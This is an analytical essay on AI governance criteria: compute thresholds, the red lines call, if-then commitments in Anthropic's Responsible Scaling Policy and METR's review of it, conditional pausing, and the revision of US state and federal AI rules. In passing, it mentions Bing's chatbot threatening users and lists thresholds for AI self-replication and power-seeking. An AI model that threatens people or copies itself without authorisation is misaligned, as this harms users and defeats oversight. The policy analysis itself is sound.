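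David Sacks objects to the lower number, 10²⁵. In October a draft federal bill that he attributed to Anthropic used it to define frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks and McCandlish are describing the same trend. As computation gets cheaper, more startups will reach 10²⁵, and as training gets more efficient, more dangerous models will stay below 10²⁶. Any fixed number will cover too many companies, miss too many models, or both. A revenue threshold can exempt the startups, but it can't extend the rules to efficient models below the computation threshold.

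Some researchers would rather measure how well a model performs than how much computation went into training it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers compare their models by perplexity (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower score is better. It would reflect improvements in training methods that a count of operations misses. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

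Companies could also manipulate perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text worse than its abilities would suggest, and could stay within a limit meant to stop it. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing. But developers would first have to agree on which text to use and how to score it, and a count of operations is easier to explain.

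Simplicity has drawbacks in other rules too. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) wanted to limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. They acknowledge that the simplest definition of capabilities activities would count everything an AI company does. It would be easy to apply and hard to evade, but a company that had reached its limit could not use its spare computers for safety research. So they chose a more complicated definition, and suggested dropping some of its exceptions if it proved too hard to apply.

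California at least has a procedure for reconsidering its threshold. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether legislators should update the law's definitions. But if California alone moved to 10²⁵, its threshold would no longer match those of New York and Illinois, and OpenAI and other companies value that consistency. The three states would find it easier to change their thresholds together, and a federal law could make that unnecessary.

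### Red lines without the lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which appeared on 22 September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. More than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations backed it. The call left out numbers and much else, including what those things were.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought this made the call nearly empty. To him, a red line is a clear threshold that triggers drastic action when crossed. The organisers had listed candidates in a separate FAQ, including bans on mass surveillance and on AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction. Habryka replied that almost none had a clear threshold and that existing AI had arguably already crossed the one on weapons. He made up three bad red lines in the same style, including one against AI that takes water from communities short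 of it, and said he could not tell from the call why these did not qualify. He feared that the signatories had agreed to quite different things and would fall out when they discovered it.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the organisers, answered that they had left the lines out on purpose. He said that naming one would probably have made the project fail, and that even the core team was unsure about the wording and thought some versions would do harm. He wanted governments to negotiate the lines and a technical body to keep the definitions up to date. He did not mind that a line might be arbitrary. He argued that nuclear and aviation regulators can work with a limit such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, even though the limit could have been set ten times higher or lower.

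The history of 10²⁶ supports Segerie on that last point, since an arbitrary number became standard in three states, though a president had published it first. One of Schelling's experiments suggests why that matters. Two people had to divide $16 without conferring, after one had lost the money and the other had found it. A mediator suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, and all 15 participants wrote down that split. The call's signatories were prominent enough to serve a similar role, but they made no suggestion.

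Supporters of red lines accept that someone must eventually define them precisely. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, calls for each line to be precise enough for a developer to test a system against it. It proposes starting with clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then using cases to narrow the grey area between them. According to the article, this is easier for unauthorised self-copying than for power-seeking, because almost any useful system tries to get resources for its task.

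Schelling's nuclear exercise could settle part of the dispute with little effort. Someone could ask each signatory to write down, without conferring, the one red line they most wanted governments to adopt. If most wrote the same line, Habryka's worry about conflicting expectations would be much weaker, and the negotiators would know where to start.

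## Do criteria fixed in advance make commitments last?

The organisers of the red lines call wanted governments to decide later where each line lies. Others want to settle the criteria before anyone knows whose plans they will upset. Scientists do this by pre-registering their studies, and AI companies have tried something similar since 2023.

### Pre-registration in science

A researcher who pre-registers a study files a dated public plan before seeing the data. The plan gives the hypothesis, the number of participants, the main outcome and the method of analysis.

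Choosing the outcome in advance stops researchers from picking one after they have seen the results. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a researcher measures its effect on 20 unrelated outcomes, from blood pressure to sleep. Each comparison has a 5 percent chance of looking significant by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A researcher who reports only that outcome appears to have run a successful trial. Even an honest researcher can do this, because it is easy to persuade yourself that you meant to study sleep all along. If the plan is public, readers can check whether the reported outcome is the one the researcher planned to test.

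Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared large heart-disease trials funded by one American institute. A significant benefit was found in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, when a public trial registry opened, and in 2 of the 25 published later. Other research practices changed too, so registering plans in advance may not explain the whole drop. Registration also does little good if nobody checks the plans. Ben Goldacre and colleagues, in *COMPare* (2019), compared 67 trials in leading medical journals with their plans and found 58 had misreported outcomes.

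Pre-registered criteria in policy work the same way. Before the result is in, a company or government names four things: the evidence that will count, the threshold, the judge and the response. For example, a company could name all four by promising to withhold a model if an outside laboratory finds that it helps biology students complete more than half the steps in making a listed pathogen. A promise to "act if our models become dangerous" names none of them. Dario Amodei's November essay makes a similar promise. Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The response is clear, but the evidence, the threshold and the choice of judge are all left to the company.

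### A model of keeping a promise

Precision should matter because it makes a broken promise easier to recognise. Let *p* be the chance that others recognise a breach, *C* the cost to the company if they do, and *G* what it gains by breaking its word. A company that cares about nothing else keeps its promise when

*p* × *C* > *G*

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the cost is 50 and the gain is 20. If the promise is vague, *p* might be 0.2. The expected cost of a breach is then 10, which is less than the gain, so the company breaks its word. If the promise is precise and *p* is 0.9, the expected cost rises to 45 and the company keeps it. The company's choice changes at a *p* of 0.4, where the expected cost equals the gain.

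Even the precise promise fails if the gain rises above 45, which could happen when a rival is about to release a better AI system. The model also leaves out people who keep promises because they think they should, and promises that turn out to be mistakes.

Its most serious omission is that the company can usually rewrite the criterion. Suppose that amending the promise before releasing the model does the company 5 units of harm through bad publicity. Keeping the promise is worth 0, breaking it is worth 20 − 45 = −25, and amending it is worth 20 − 5 = 15. The company therefore amends the promise and releases the model without breaking a promise. A precise criterion protects the public in this example only if amending it does the company more than 20 units of harm.

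Companies may also foresee the consequences of precise criteria and keep theirs vague. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies resist written triggers because ambiguity helps them in negotiations with regulators and competitors. It proposes that a public authority keep a registry of dated if-then plans from AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if its trigger was met and it didn't act. In the model, the registry raises *p* and the bond raises *C*.

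### Pauses that depend on test results

Some people who reject an immediate halt to AI development support a conditional pause, which begins only when a model reaches a set level of danger. The trigger might be a model that can do 80 percent of the subtasks needed to copy itself onto new computers, with 80 percent reliability. Supporters argue that researchers would learn more from a later pause, because they would have more powerful models to study. They also expect less opposition, since nobody has to give up anything they already do. But a conditional pause is harder to explain than a ban and has more parts for a company to manipulate. Governments may also need years to set one up, and a model could reach the trigger before they finish.

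*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) extended the idea to a whole industry. Under this proposal, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. All the developers also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. Work resumes once they have analysed the danger and met certain safety thresholds.

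Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. In the weakest, companies pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they sign an agreement to pause. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests. In the strongest, the law requires the tests and the pause. One obstacle is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, though a shared auditor might ease the problem.

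The scheme has evidence, possible judges and a response, but no threshold. Alaga and Schuett call the threshold one of the most important parts and one of the hardest to define, and they leave defining it to others. They also don't say how alike two models must be to count as similar. They cite the 2023 expert survey, in which 93 percent agreed that companies should pause on detecting "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but experts who agree on that could still disagree about which models have such capabilities.

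The gap could seriously damage cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments in which players contribute money to avert a shared catastrophe. When players are unsure where the danger point lies, contributions collapse, even among those who would prefer to cooperate.

### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Governments can also prepare their response before a crisis. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), the Chatham House paper that proposes crisis powers for AI safety institutes, recommends drafting treaties now for use after an AI disaster. It sets three conditions: governments must settle the core obligations and wording beforehand, the draft must come in parts that they can match to the crisis, and institutions able to enforce it must be ready. Crossing an agreed red line would trigger particular procedures, such as reporting a threat when someone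 uses AI to design a biological weapon.

Their precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigeration. A US-led draft was ready years before governments agreed on it. This shows that a draft can survive a long wait, but it is weaker evidence about crises because no sudden disaster brought about the agreement.

The same paper cites COVID-19 as a warning. Governments disputed the virus's origin and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization had no enforcement powers. The pandemic was severe enough to force cooperation but produced few lasting arrangements for handling the next one. A red line agreed in advance might shorten the argument over whether an AI incident counts as a disaster. But it would not make governments sign a draft agreement, and they would break no promise by not signing.

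### Anthropic's changing criteria

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, provides the longest record of if-then commitments in AI. If a model reached a certain capability, such as giving serious help with biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. Under a 2025 version, the company could deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough below the next threshold or the stricter safeguards were in place.

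The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records what happened to the criteria.

| Date | Criterion | What Anthropic did | Its reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to replicate on its own | Made it a prompt for more testing instead of a trigger for stricter safeguards | The ability, at the level first chosen, did not call for those safeguards |
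| October 2024 | Tests specified in advance | Replaced them with a duty to argue that a model is well short of the threshold | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious |
| October 2024 | Longest time between full assessments | Doubled it from three months to six | Staff were testing often at the expense of testing well |
| March 2025 | Defining the next level's tests by the time models reach the current level | Dropped it | Capabilities do not come grouped in neat levels |
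| May 2025 | Security against insiders | Excluded all sophisticated insiders, where it had excluded only some | The threats at that level did not warrant it |
| February 2026 | Safeguards that apply whatever competitors do | Replaced them with more modest company plans and recommendations for the industry | One company cannot make the industry safe by stopping alone |
| May 2026 | Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Redefined the threshold | To match the real threat better |
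| April and July 2026 | Automation of AI research | Redefined the threshold twice | The wording did not capture what Anthropic meant |

The policy did affect what Anthropic built. In May 2025 Anthropic was unsure whether its new model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, but it introduced the stricter safeguards because it could no longer show that the model was safely below that threshold. These safeguards included filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing its staff to develop the filters and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to publish similar frameworks within months. This is the company's own assessment, but the safeguards exist and cost money to run.

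Anthropic made two of the changes in the table in the two months before those safeguards took effect. It stopped promising to define tests for the next level, and it narrowed the list of thieves its security had to stop. Its reasons for both may be sound. Still, if a drug company changed the main outcome of a trial a few weeks before seeing the results, doctors would trust the trial less, even if the company had a good explanation.

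The rewrite of February 2026 went much further. Anthropic gave three main reasons: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have betrayed the policy's purpose. It deserves some credit for changing the policy openly instead, but under the model, we would also expect this from a company that finds a precise promise burdensome.

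Some conditional commitments survive. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make that case and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither promise applies in a tight race with a rival whose safeguards are weak or unknown, though Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Both promises depend on knowing what happens inside other companies, and without outside auditors Anthropic could rarely be sure that the conditions for either were met.

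### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to write a criterion for something new. The company counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts it as met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

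"Double" here means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If computing power triples in a normal year and training methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is 9 times, and a year at double the pace would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed.

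In August 2026 Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than a factor of 2. The evaluator METR saw the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied 1.97. No measurement of AI progress is accurate enough to distinguish that from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

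Anthropic had also redefined the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date METR was considering. Under the new wording, the threshold is not met if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stays constant. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the revision near the start. No public evidence shows that the revision changed the answer, but outsiders cannot rule out that it did, because the data are confidential.

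On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. According to a document dated the day before, its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. Both statements can be true because the policy counts expected doublings as well as observed ones. Zinner found no separate announcement. Companies can face lawsuits over misleading statements to investors, which may have given Anthropic a stronger reason to be candid than the policy did.

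Under the policy, Anthropic plans to respond to this threshold with ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, tests of its models' behaviour and better methods for finding ways around its safeguards, but it does not promise to stop. Even a full outside review is required only when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold. Since Anthropic says the threshold is met but Mythos 5.2 probably doesn't meet it, the duty to obtain a review arguably hasn't begun.

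Twenty days after the filing, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and it is using the time to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety, not to any particular incident. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. The policy specifies no fixed length for a delay, so the company's most costly step seems to have rested more on judgement than on criteria fixed in advance.

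The pause may not have cost Anthropic much. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that keeping a safety promise can cost less than executives fear.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two large developers use similar triggers. OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical, and Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels, with alerts when a model is getting close to one.

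Both companies have also changed which risks they track. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and said that other company policies would cover it. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, a similar risk, to its Frontier Safety Framework. If companies write their own criteria, each company decides which risks to include.

OpenAI handled its threshold for biological and chemical risk much as Anthropic had. In July 2025 it applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, although it lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind reported the same year that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. In these cases the thresholds did some good despite their ambiguity, because the companies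 treated uncertainty as a reason to act.

All three frameworks make some allowance for competitors. OpenAI's 2025 revision lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, as long as it publicly discloses the change. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework says its safeguards are worth much less to society if other developers don't adopt them. Mengesha found a similar clause in Anthropic's earlier policy and classed it as a relaxation of commitments. This agreement supports Anthropic's claim that the problem is collective. The allowances also mean that one careless developer could give all three a reason to lower their standards.

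### Demands for evidence before regulation

Some people make the related argument that legislators should have proof of danger before they adopt a rule. Governor Newsom made it when he vetoed SB 1047. Seventeen researchers made it more carefully in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), arguing that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. The concern is reasonable, because a strict rule based on a mistaken theory can waste a great deal of money, and the legislature may be slow to repeal it.

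Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study easily measured harms more than others. And a clean record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986.

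Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for evidence with older ones. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 a physicist called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. They note that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that the article did not disclose. The history shows that industries can use this argument to delay regulation, but the people using it about AI may still be right, and Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating them as a single camp.

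Casper and colleagues' criticism of the article's four milestones is more useful. One milestone is a taxonomy of AI risks, and they reply that a large one already exists. If that one doesn't count, nobody has said what would. A demand for more evidence has the same weakness as a vague promise, because nobody can tell when it has been met. Legislators could ask opponents of a bill to write down which findings would change their minds and which rule they would then support. Supporters could say what result would lead them to withdraw the bill.

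Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, and list 15 aims for such rules. Third-party verification fits this approach well because legislators learn something about a company from an audit whether the danger turns out to be large or small. The demand for a high standard of evidence is therefore a better argument against a ban on training than against audits.

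### Revising a criterion without escaping it

Companies do need to be able to revise their criteria for AI, because fixed tests soon become useless as models improve. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests are no longer much use for judging the danger. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish.

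Criteria fixed in advance may not last, because companies can change them whenever they like. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Its board must approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, but the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

Scheduled review would let a company loosen its criteria only on fixed dates, making it harder to time a change to suit a particular model. A waiting period would help more. In the earlier example, amending the promise was attractive because the company gained 20 immediately. If a looser criterion took effect only six months after publication, the company would lose most of that gain, since a frontier model is worth much less half a year late. Stricter criteria could still apply at once. The drawback of a waiting period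 is that a company might have to follow an outdated rule for a few months.

Another weakness is that the company decides whether it has met its own threshold, which an outside judge addresses. At Anthropic, outside review has got as far as METR examining internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewing staff. METR concluded that some of Anthropic's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

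METR's independence had limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that redactions existed. METR's opinion does not bind Anthropic, whose chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a risk report, although the Trust can now demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. METR published on 5 November, and Anthropic announced five days later that it had met the threshold. The review may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares and had its own data.

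Better public data would make any judge's work easier to check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Outsiders could track these measures over time even if they disagreed about what counts as a doubling.

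Companies seem able to keep precise promises that they can fulfil alone. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find them. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that, by the company's own assessment, it met the goal on 6 October. The company has also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Neither goal requires it to give up a product, so they are weak evidence of how it would treat a promise that did.

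Amodei now wants legislation for promises of that kind. Ortutay reports that he favours blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. The company could no longer rewrite an if-then commitment alone once it was law, though a legislature could still change it by a vote.

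## Can an AI rule be undone once it is enacted?

Governments also change their AI rules, though usually more slowly than companies do. Since January 2025, President Trump has revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, Colorado has replaced its main AI law before the law took effect, and the European Union has postponed part of the AI Act. Republicans in Washington have also repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI, with little success so far.

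### Revoking the 2023 order

Joe Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and three days later told officials to look for actions taken under it that they should also undo. An executive order is a president's instruction to the government, so the next president can cancel it with a signature. In September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a regulation that would have made the order's reporting duty for large training runs harder to undo, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

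Some of Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI survived. A 2024 memorandum required agencies to list their AI systems, tell people when AI affected a decision, let them opt out, and give them human review and a way to appeal. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, note that the Trump administration's April 2025 replacement kept the lists, the appeals and human oversight, but dropped the notice and opt-out requirements.

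The lists were the most firmly established. Agencies first had to make them in December 2020, during Trump's first term, and Congress put the requirement into a statute two years later. The appeals had no such history but also survived, so a statute can't fully explain why both did.

### The ten-year ban on state laws

Preemption means that a higher level of government bars lower ones from making their own rules on a subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz made the ban a condition of federal broadband money, then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican who wanted to protect her state's musicians from AI imitations. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

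That vote makes the opposition look larger than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once he had lost, as did other senators who had been willing to accept it a day earlier. But the ban lacked a majority in a Republican-controlled Senate, partly because Republican governors and attorneys general had objected to losing their states' laws.

In November 2025, Republicans in Congress tried again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025). They failed again, and Trump turned to an executive order.

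### The December 2025 order

A president cannot cancel a state law by order. Federal law overrides state law when Congress has legislated, or when an agency acts under powers Congress gave it. The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), which Trump signed on 11 December, therefore relied on indirect means. It directed the Justice Department to sue states, the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when existing consumer law overrode state rules. California had the most to lose because it had passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

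The Justice Department set up its task force on 9 January. The attorney general's memo made challenging state AI regulations the task force's "sole responsibility", according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found in late April that other agencies had neither completed nor announced three steps due on 11 March. In June the Commerce Department still had not published its list or its funding notice, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that generally opposes heavy regulation of business.

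On 1 July, the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act to the extent that the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. By then, Colorado had already repealed its act, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

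States kept introducing AI bills, and the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, counted more in 2026 than in 2025 (The News International, *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning*, 2026). Some Republican state lawmakers signed a joint letter on the subject, which the law firm Mintz (2026) read as a sign of resistance to the administration's campaign.

However, introducing a bill is easier than passing one. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* describes the failure of one such bill in Utah, under which AI developers would have had to make public how they manage safety risks and protect children. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, expected to try again. Trump's order may have worked better as pressure on legislators in his own party than as a legal tool, though many state bills fail without a president opposing them.

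The administration has won little in court so far. In August the Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The judge refused in September to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI appealed. The judge did not decide whether the ban violates the right to free speech, so other states can conclude from the ruling only that a late challenge may fail.

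### Colorado's replacement

Colorado's 2024 act was the first broad state law on AI discrimination. It required companies to take reasonable care that "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, did not discriminate. Many companies using these systems also had to assess the systems' effects. When Governor Jared Polis signed the act, he asked legislators to improve it. In August 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026.

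xAI sued on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the act itself compelled and authorised discrimination, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes one of the department's officials accusing Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act against xAI while the court considered whether to block it, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains, and Government Technology reported that a judge put enforcement on hold.

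Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Legislators would probably have changed the act in May even without the lawsuit, because they had been trying to revise it for two years, the original was due to take effect in June, and their session was about to end. The lawsuit may have affected how much they gave up.

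From January 2027, companies in Colorado must tell people when they use automated technology in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and insurance. Someone who gets a bad result can obtain a plain explanation within 30 days, correct false data and ask for a human to reconsider. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before suing.

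PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents Colorado's new law as shifting attention from the technology to its results. EPIC complained that the law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". EPIC has the better argument when a problem shows up only across many decisions. A woman whom a hiring tool rejects can now ask for a human review, but she cannot tell from her own case that the tool rejects women twice as often as men, because finding that out requires testing the tool.

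Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the 2024 act "pretty aggressive". In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), he said he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time". The 2024 act was politically acceptable enough to pass, but not enough to stay in place until it took effect.

### Europe's postponement

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties for high-risk systems were due to start two years later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards for companies to follow were not ready. Amendments adopted in 2026 moved the start to December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices.

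The duties for developers of general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the EU did not postpone them. Most of the large developers had by then signed the code of practice that explains how to comply. AI auditing also lacks standards, so its rules could be delayed for the same reason. California's legislators had expected a distant start date to give auditors time to prepare, but in Europe the standards were not finished in the time allowed, and this became an argument for extending it.

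### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has not repealed Local Law 144, its law on hiring software, but few employers seem to follow it. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

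The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it recommends 30 percent of the men who apply and 18 percent of the women, the women's "impact ratio" is 18/30, or 0.6. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, although the employer might face a lawsuit under older discrimination laws. Gaikwad and colleagues cite research that concluded the city had established procedural compliance and left others to fix problems.

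For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5 percent of the employers had published an audit. The others did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that publishes nothing has no such tool, has one but thinks it exempt, or is ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues called "null compliance".

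The city hardly tried to find out. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department relied on complaints and had received only two in two years, which is not surprising because applicants rarely know that software rejected them.

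Frontier developers should find it harder to ignore Illinois's audit requirement. The law covers only a few large, well-known companies, and each must publish a report. If one did not, journalists would notice within days. But the Illinois law shares the other weakness, since a company does not have to change its model after a bad audit.

### How AI became partisan in some states

The administration's attack on Colorado's act was about race and "woke" ideology, and the act's sponsors were Democrats. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, helps explain why some AI rules become partisan while others don't.

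In December 2021 the researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed their survey. Of the respondents, 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73 percent considered its social and ethical risks a major concern, with little difference between Democrats and Republicans. The parties disagreed about how to regulate, with 67 percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans favoring formal government regulation. Most Republicans preferred a softer approach. On the question closest to audits, 45 percent supported requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, and support did not differ significantly by party.

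A response rate of about 2 percent is low, and legislators who cared about AI were probably more likely to answer. The researchers therefore also studied the debates behind four sets of rules:

- In Idaho in 2019, a Republican proposed rules for software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Opponents disputed that it was racially biased, so supporters dropped a requirement to show that it was free of bias and kept one to open it to public inspection. The bill then passed unanimously.
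- Illinois passed a law in 2019 with support from both parties that made employers get consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. In 2021 some Republicans opposed an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race.
- Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote, after insurers testified on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other.
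- A year later, Colorado's restrictions on facial recognition won some Republican votes. Six academics testified in favour, and the police were divided.

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can set off a partisan fight: how supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who speaks for and against it, and which existing policy area it falls into. They call choosing a friendlier policy area "subsystem shopping." In Colorado, supporters did this with facial recognition by covering schools as well as the police, which kept the debate from being only about crime.

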